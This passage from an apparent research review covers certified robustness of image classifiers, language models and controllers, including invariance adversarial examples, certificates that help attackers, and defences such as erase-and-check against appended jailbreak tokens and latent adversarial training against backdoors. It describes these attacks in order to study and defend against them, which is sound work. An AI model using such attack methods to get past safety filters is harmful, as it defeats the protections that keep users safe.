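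PGD training protected the network against other norm-bounded attacks much better than against the rest. Perceptual training had the opposite pattern, but two of the four attacks in that column use the same kind of distance as its training, so they were not entirely new. CARD-Deck was the most accurate on shifted images but had almost no resistance to attack. Across the CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, robustness to the training attack was almost uncorrelated with robustness to the bending attack, although it did predict robustness to colour changes.

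Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, using 100 ImageNet classes, that norm-bounded training still gives some protection against unfamiliar attacks. Their score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy that training on that attack achieves, so 100 means the two are equal. The six unseen attacks were an l1 attack, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, and simulated fog, snow and textured noise.

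| l-infinity training radius | Clean accuracy | Score, l-infinity attack | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a radius of 4/255 tripled the score on unseen attacks and reduced clean accuracy by less than three points. Increasing the radius beyond about 8/255 lowered both. The best l2-trained network did better, with an average score of 50.7.

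Adversarial patches, which alter a small region as strongly as the attacker likes, also fall outside the usual norm balls. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found them especially damaging when combined with natural noise. Attention-based models performed better than convolutional ones, but according to the paper, neither is ready for real-world use.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, disagrees with part of its argument. He thinks the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Developers should therefore estimate how often attacks will occur and choose a model accordingly. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, PGD training cut clean accuracy by 7.9 points but raised accuracy under PGD by 42.3. If all errors are equally harmful, the PGD-trained network is the better choice once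 attackers perturb more than about 16% of the inputs. This calculation assumes norm-bounded attacks, so the 42.3-point gain is irrelevant if attackers draw lines across the image instead.

### When the correct answer changes inside the ball

A model can fail by keeping its answer when it should change, as well as by changing it when it shouldn't. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls an input an invariance adversarial example if it lies within ε of the original and has a different true class, but the model gives it the same label as the original.

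The researchers made such images from handwritten digits. For each test digit, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the l-infinity radius allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new digit.

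| Radius | Successful, made by the program | Successful, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. It gave the original label on 96% of the 100 images the program made for that radius, which is consistent with the proof. But its labels matched people's on only 63% of those images, and on only 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were mathematically correct, but for many of these images they guaranteed a wrong answer. Mangal and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because the true label changes within the balls, so the 87% is not a lower bound on the network's accuracy under attack.

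The usual benchmark radius for digits, 0.3, is also large enough to turn some digits into different ones. If this is possible for about 21% of digits, a network with a certified accuracy of 94% must misclassify some image within the radius for at least 15% of all digits (94 + 21 − 100), because it is certified to keep the original label there. The 21% comes from only 100 images, so the estimate is rough, but part of the progress on this benchmark probably consists of learning to ignore real changes.

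Undefended networks have the problem too, though to a lesser degree. On images altered at radius 0.3 that people then labelled differently, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did. Networks trained at radii below 0.1 were also more vulnerable than the undefended network.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this, because the digit collection contains only clean, centred images. There, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and is very hard to change with small perturbations. A network can score well by relying on this count, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

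Photographs are less affected at today's radii. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an l2 norm of 19, far larger than the certified ImageNet radii discussed earlier. They also cite an l-infinity perturbation of 16/255, four times the benchmark radius for ImageNet, that makes a cat look like a shower curtain. The exception is CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues found such changes at about the benchmark radius.

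Shrinking the radius avoids these errors but also excludes harmless changes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip altered in four ways. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave the fruit recognisable, but the fourth change produces an image of another class. All four changes have an l-infinity norm of 240/255, so any l-infinity radius that includes the first three also includes the fourth.

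One alternative measures how far a perturbation moves the image towards other classes. For each direction that leads to a different true class, it divides the movement in that direction by the distance at which the class changes. The largest result is the perturbation's threat. Suppose the only such direction is an increase in the first coordinate, and the class changes after 0.5. Then the perturbation (0.4, 0) has a threat of 0.8, while the much larger perturbation (0, 3) has a threat of 0. The perturbations whose threat is below a given limit form a convex set, so existing attacks can work with them.

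In practice, the directions have to come from training images, so the set is only an estimate. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a program could classify it by finding the nearest labelled example.

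### Other attacks and published certificates

A certificate for small input changes gives no protection against someone who plants a hidden trigger in the training data or copies the model by querying it. It also doesn't cover the rest of the system, which must handle situations that even a perfectly stable classifier cannot, such as a missing stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues note that a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway, since signs fall over in the wind.

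Certificates can also help attackers. A certificate gives a distance from an input within which no adversarial example exists, so an attacker can skip that region and search beyond it. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) reports that an attack using this information found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, with a median perturbation more than 10% smaller. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

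Publishing a model's certificates does not weaken the guarantee, because an attacker still cannot succeed within the certified radius. Withholding them does not always keep them secret, since anyone who has the weights of a Lipschitz network can compute its certificates. It makes sense to withhold certificates when users can only query the model, because they need the answer and only the operator needs the radius.

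### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers don't restrict themselves to norm balls and that the practical impact of this research is unclear. They defend norm-bounded robustness as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails under changes nobody can see also fails any broader requirement that includes those changes. Methods for norm balls can also be a starting point for other perturbation sets, such as rotations. No general definition of "looks the same" is available as an alternative, because a neural network that judged similarity would itself be open to attack. Muthukumar and colleagues report this weakness in existing perceptual distances.

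Another argument for certification is that it ends the contest between attacks and defences for norm-bounded attackers. A third is that robustness has side benefits. Mangal and colleagues cite work that links norm-bounded robustness to better transfer learning, more interpretable decisions, and better detection of unfamiliar inputs. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, also reports that certified models generalise well to images with certain corruptions.

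The first argument, that stability is a minimum requirement, is more convincing at some radii than others. At 1/255, the precision of an eight-bit image, it is hard to think of an application where the answer should change. At 0.4 on handwritten digits, keeping the same answer is often wrong, so stability cannot be a minimum requirement. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the loss of clean accuracy also makes the test set attack about four times as easy for attackers who can submit any image they like.

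Certification rules out successful attacks inside the ball, but Gilmer and colleagues' experiments show how easily attacks succeed outside it. The evidence that robust training also protects against other changes to the input is mixed. Kang and colleagues' results support a limited benefit against unseen attacks at small radii, while Li and colleagues' PGD-trained network was much less accurate on shifted images than CARD-Deck, which did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

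Cullen and colleagues agree in principle with the reply that any improvement in security is worth having, even if it is incomplete. But they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and lead them to neglect other protection, and they warn of "security theater". This is a prediction about behaviour, and they offer no measurements of how users interpret certificates. Their concern is a good reason to state the norm, radius and assumptions next to every certificate, but a weaker reason to stop computing certificates, especially since both groups agree on what a certificate proves.

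### Certificates in safety assurance

In a regulated field, a developer has to support each safety claim with evidence, and a certificate can be one piece of it. Cullen and colleagues point to the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, both of which describe risk management as continuous monitoring with many parts. A record of certificates may be enough for a small organisation's audit, but a larger organisation would have to decide how other staff and programs should act on them.

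The collision-avoidance network in MathWorks' tutorial shows how this could work in aviation. A safety argument based on the proof that the advice is stable in one encounter, with 3% uncertainty in both speeds, would also need evidence for several other claims:

- The speed sensors are accurate to within 3%, which requires tests of the sensors.
- The advice is right when the readings are exact, which requires simulated encounters or review by experts.
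- The result holds for other encounters, which requires proofs over whole ranges of positions and speeds. These are feasible for a small network with few inputs but not for a camera network.
- The software on board computes the same function as the verified network, including its rounding.

As with eight-bit images, an instrument's precision sets the radius here, and engineers can test whether the 3% is realistic.

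A running system can also use certificates to decide which predictions to act on. Mangal and colleagues suggest that it could reject uncertified inputs or pass them to a person. They cite findings that vision models tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are stable, and that more accurate perception allows stronger proofs of the whole system's safety. For example, a hypothetical model certifies 700 of 1,000 images and correctly classifies 98% of those, but only 70% of the rest. Acting on every prediction would give an error rate of 10.4%, while acting only on certified ones would give 2%.

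The other 300 images need a safe fallback, such as slowing the vehicle down. Since an attacker can cause rejections deliberately, the fallback has to remain safe even if the model certifies nothing for a long time. If the vehicle stopped in the fast lane whenever the model couldn't certify a camera image, exploiting the fallback would be easier than fooling the classifier.

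## Applying the methods to language models and controllers

A pixel can change by 1/255, but the smallest edit to a text replaces, deletes or inserts a whole token (a word, part of a word or a character). Even that may reverse the meaning. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier certified against every one-word substitution must give both sentences the same label, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

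### What a certificate for text can state

The developer therefore has to choose edits that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Researchers mostly use four perturbation sets.

| Perturbation set | What the certificate states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | The decision is the same for every combination of listed substitutes | Insertions, deletions and unlisted synonyms |
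| Edit distance | The decision is the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions | Longer edits, such as a full paraphrase |
| Inserted or appended tokens | A safety filter still flags a harmful prompt after an attacker adds up to d tokens | Rewording of the prompt itself |
| Ball in embedding space | The decision is the same for every small shift in the numbers that represent the words | Most real changes of word |

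For a model that writes long answers, "the same decision" also needs a definition. A developer can use a second classifier to label each answer harmful or harmless and require that label to stay the same, though the guarantee then depends on that classifier's accuracy. Requiring identical text is too strict, since two refusals in different words are equally safe. Requiring the same next token covers only one step. If a verifier had to certify every token of a 500-token answer and succeeded on each with an independent probability of 99%, it would certify the whole answer less than 1% of the time.

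### Interval bounds over word substitutions

Two papers from 2019 applied interval bound propagation (IBP) to text classifiers. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word with any of up to eight similar words. The median film review in the IMDB collection then has 10^31 possible versions.

Treating all similar words as one symbol, which might seem simpler, can merge words with opposite meanings because similarity forms long chains. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

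Their method instead uses each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network. For every position in the text, it finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the original word and its substitutes. If the embeddings are (0.5, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5), the first coordinate ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.5. IBP then passes the boxes through the network to compute a lower limit on the margin. A positive limit proves that no combination of substitutes changes the decision.

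The box also contains points that represent no word, such as (0.3, 0.2), which makes the bounds looser. Jia and colleagues therefore trained an extra layer that rearranges the embeddings so boxes fit them more closely. Without it, they could not get certified accuracy above 52.2% on their development set.

With IBP training, a convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 test reviews and an accuracy of 75.0% under a search-based attack. Its true worst-case accuracy on those reviews therefore lies between these two figures. Adding random substitutions to the training data instead gave an accuracy of 35.2% under attack and a certified accuracy of only 0.3%. IBP training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the data took two to four times as long. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

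Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limited the number of changes instead. They take each possible single change, stretch it by the permitted number of changes, and use the stretched points as the corners of a shape. This shape is smaller than a box around the embeddings, which lets every word change at once. If each of 20 words can lower a linear score by 0.1, the box allows the score to fall by 2.0, while the smaller shape for three changes allows a fall of 0.3, the true maximum. Certification takes as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

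Because text is discrete, it was also possible to test every permitted version of a sentence when few changes were allowed. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a character-level classifier on film-review sentences with up to three keyboard typos each.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | After testing every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typos added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
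| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

For typos, the full test showed that the adversarially trained network failed on almost two thirds of the sentences that it had classified correctly under the attack, although it scored slightly higher than IBP when only the attack was used. The two methods were much closer for synonym substitutions, where adversarial training scored 74.6% on the full test and IBP 76.5%. A sentence had at most 5,136 versions with synonym substitutions, compared with 1.4 million with typos, so the attack had fewer versions to miss.

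These networks had only a few layers. Attention, which transformers use to weigh words against one another, makes the intervals wider. Suppose two words have attention scores that can each lie between 0 and 1. IBP allows each word a weight of up to 0.73, so its upper bounds add up to 1.46, although the actual weights always sum to 1. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT, a widely used transformer, and got no usable result because the intervals grew exponentially with depth. The paper's own method certified 76.45% on IMDB. Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds for models that produce text, such as translation systems.

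### Deleting or masking words at random

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the base model's answers. Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so Huang, Marchant and colleagues instead delete each token with probability p, classify the remaining text, and take a majority vote over many such copies.

The certificate follows from a short argument. Suppose an attacker substitutes r tokens. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is the same as it would have been for the original text. If the original text gets class A with probability μ, the altered text must therefore get it with probability at least

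μ − (1 − p^r).

Class A keeps its majority as long as this bound is above 0.5. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that the same bound covers insertions and deletions, although the smoothing uses only deletions.

The method was tested on malware detection, where the input is a program's bytes and real attackers make edits of this kind. At p = 99.5%, the detector had a clean accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. Its certified accuracy was 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes, using at most a few thousand model runs per file. The loss in accuracy depends on the data. On a second collection, p = 99% reduced clean accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

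Ordinary sentences tolerate much less deletion. Even with a model that is always right, certification requires p^r to be at least 0.5, so p must be above 50% to certify a single edit in practice. To cover 20 appended tokens, p must be about 96.6%, which leaves around seven words of a 200-word prompt, too few for most prompts to keep their meaning.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate for longer texts because they have more words to spare. To keep about 50 words, for example, it deletes half of a 100-word text and 95% of a 1,000-word text. The paper applies the method to RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, on four tasks, including detecting spam and classifying film reviews. Each text required 5,000 model runs, 1,000 to choose the class and 4,000 to certify it. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with a fixed deletion rate,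 and clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also report that the median number of certified texts grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, that is only about five more permitted edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more. They acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

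Masking replaces random words with a blank marker instead of deleting them. The text keeps its length, so the certificate covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions. *CluCERT* (2025) masks words and fills the gaps with similar ones, which preserves more of the meaning. Random substitution can still reduce clean accuracy. In the 2022 comparison that included BERT, the earlier smoothing method SAFER gained some robustness, but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

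A model that generates answers must produce a whole new answer for each random copy of the input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore studies how the certified radius shrinks with fewer copies. It certifies models that read both images and text against attacks meant to bypass their safety training, but only for changes to the image.

### Checking shortened versions of a prompt

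For appended tokens, a much simpler certificate is available. In 2024, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless. To protect against up to d appended tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, then repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Refuse the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

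If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original, so the system refuses the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original. This holds for any deterministic filter, including a large transformer that no verifier could handle. If the filter flags 950 of 1,000 unaltered harmful prompts, the certified detection rate on that set is 95%.

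The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. With d = 20 and a received prompt of 100 tokens, the defence needs 21 checks if the tokens are appended, 1,811 if they are inserted as a block anywhere in the prompt, and more than 10^20 if they can be scattered throughout it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites this work as an example of how poorly certified defences scale.

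Extra checks also cause more false alarms, because the system refuses a harmless prompt if it flags any version of it. If each of 21 checks had an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, the system would refuse 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions overlap. The certificate doesn't limit these refusals, and it doesn't cover a harmful request that the attacker rewrites from scratch.

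### Adversarial training inside the model

Adversarial training on text is slow because the attack has to search through combinations of tokens at every update. Jia and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search by attacking the embeddings, where gradient steps work as they do for pixels. In its simplest form, the objective is

minimise over θ: the average over harmful prompts x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e(x) + δ, r) ].

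Here e(x) is the list of embeddings for the prompt, r is a safe response such as a refusal, and L is high when the model is unlikely to give that response. The attack shifts the embeddings to make a refusal less likely, and training then makes the refusal more likely given the shifted embeddings. A second loss on ordinary requests keeps the model from refusing everything.

Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues also studied in 2024, applies δ to the activations in the model's hidden layers. The reasoning is that many different prompts can put a model into a similar harmful internal state. An attack on the activations may reach that state even if nobody knows a prompt that does. But it may also reach states that no prompt can produce, and training against those can waste the model's capacity.

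Like adversarial training on images, neither method gives a certificate. The ball also has no fixed relation to real text, a mismatch that *NLP verification* (2025) calls the embedding gap. If the nearest other word is 0.3 away, a ball of radius 0.05 around each embedding contains only one real sentence, the original, so a proof for that ball would not cover any typo or synonym. An attacker who replaces one word makes a large change at one position, whereas the ball allows small changes at every position.

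*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) measured this mismatch for a small classifier, whose certified radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing. The paper therefore warns against reading the radius as a certificate against token-level attacks.

Showing whether these training methods help therefore requires tests with real prompts, including attacks designed for the particular defence. AISI lists latent adversarial training as a possible alternative because ordinary adversarial training can generalise poorly and harm useful abilities. It leaves open whether latent adversarial training can reliably remove backdoors planted in training data or resist jailbreaks absent from training.

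The record of earlier defences is a reason for caution. Huang, Marchant and colleagues report that researchers broke six of nine defences accepted at a major 2018 conference before it took place, and another thirteen soon afterwards. The typo experiment shows the same risk on text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks on language models from 2023 to 2025, and more than 200 on defences. It concludes that most of these defences still have no provable guarantee.

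### How far proofs reach on transformers

Verifiers for transformers often use zonotopes, which *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines as a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. With a and b as these multipliers, the small network's inputs are x1 = 0.5 + 0.2a and x2 = 0.4 + 0.2b. Then x1 + x2 is 0.9 + 0.2a + 0.2b and x1 − x2 is 0.1 + 0.2a − 0.2b. If a later layer subtracts one from the other, the terms in a cancel, which plain intervals cannot represent. Attention multiplies uncertain quantities, so the verifier has to enclose the products in a new zonotope, which adds slack in every layer.

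Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, reduce this slack by adjusting the bounds to each problem. They verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and in their interval analysis the advantage grew with depth.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports some of the largest whole-model results. It checked the stability of next-token predictions in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and certified 40% of 50 inputs at a radius of 0.002 in embedding space. These certificates are good evidence of stability but not proof, because the method estimates part of its bound by sampling. It multiplies that estimate by a safety factor of 2. Tests on 150 distinct inputs with this factor found no false bounds, but the true error rate could still be around 2%. Lowering the factor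 to 1.5 raised the certification rate to 54% but produced some false bounds.

Ladner and Althoff use strict verification but apply it to one layer at a time, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They wanted to check whether the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret a language model's layers behave like the layers they replace. They also describe how proofs for separate blocks could be joined. A verifier assumes a box of possible inputs for each block and bounds the block's outputs. If each block's outputs fit inside the box assumed for the next block, the proofs together cover the whole model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the assumed box was still about five times too small.

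GPT-2 itself is unstable, so better verifiers would not be enough. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of Ladner and Althoff's tests. No sound verifier could certify that the next token stays the same in these cases, though some of the changes may be harmless, since a synonym can require a different next word.

Recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running state, allow proofs that hold for texts of any length. For example, suppose each step halves the state and adds a number between −1 and 1. If the state starts between −2 and 2, it stays in that range however long the text is. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) certifies small recurrent models for contexts of any length, but only for very small sets of tokens.

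Deployed language models are far larger than any of these. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as this version of GPT-2. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition, where even the best tool left many cases unsolved, were less than a thousandth the size of GPT-2. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Current results suggest that this would require much better verifiers, or models designed to be easy to verify.

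### Controllers that act repeatedly

A controller is usually much smaller than a language model, which makes proofs easier, but its outputs are often continuous. A steering angle, for example, will nearly always change a little when a sensor reading changes, so the useful guarantee is a limit on how much the action can change.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wendl, Koller and colleagues, builds this limit into training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller to increase a reward, such as staying in lane. Their method replaces each reading with the set of all its permitted perturbations and passes that set through the controller, which gives a set that encloses every possible action. Training then increases the reward and shrinks the set of actions. Each action in the set has its own gradient, which lets the training balance performance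 against stability.

For example, suppose a linear controller receives the readings (1, 1), and each can be wrong by up to 0.1. With weights (2, −1), the action is 1 but can vary by up to 0.3 in either direction. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the action is also 1 but can vary by only 0.1. If both controllers earn the same reward, the penalty on the size of the set favours the second.

Wendl and colleagues report that verifiers could handle input perturbations up to nine times larger for their controllers than for controllers from standard reinforcement learning. This is the best case, and the ratio doesn't show how large the perturbations were. If the standard controller is verifiable only up to a sensor error of 0.001, a ninefold improvement reaches only 0.009.

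Limiting the error in each action does not make the whole trajectory safe, because each action affects the next state. Suppose a vehicle starts on course and sensor errors can push it off by up to 0.01 metres at every step. What happens after 50 steps depends on how the vehicle and controller together treat an existing deviation:

- If each step reduces the deviation by 10%, it stays below 0.1 metres.
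- If each step leaves the deviation unchanged, it can reach 0.5 metres.
- If each step increases the deviation by 10%, it can reach 11.6 metres.

The certificate for a single action could be the same in all three cases. A controller that always steers straight ahead is perfectly stable but unsafe. A large change in one action may be harmless if later actions correct it.

To prove a trajectory safe, a verifier starts with a set of possible states, computes the set of actions the controller could take from them, and uses a model of the vehicle to find every state that could come next. It repeats this at each step, checking that no set contains a collision. The sets can grow quickly because the overestimate from each step carries into the next, so a controller with small action sets is easier to verify over many steps. The proof also depends on the model of the vehicle, including limits on effects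 such as wind and worn tyres. Engineers can measure those limits for many machines, but nobody has a comparable model of what could happen next when a language model browses the web and deals with people.
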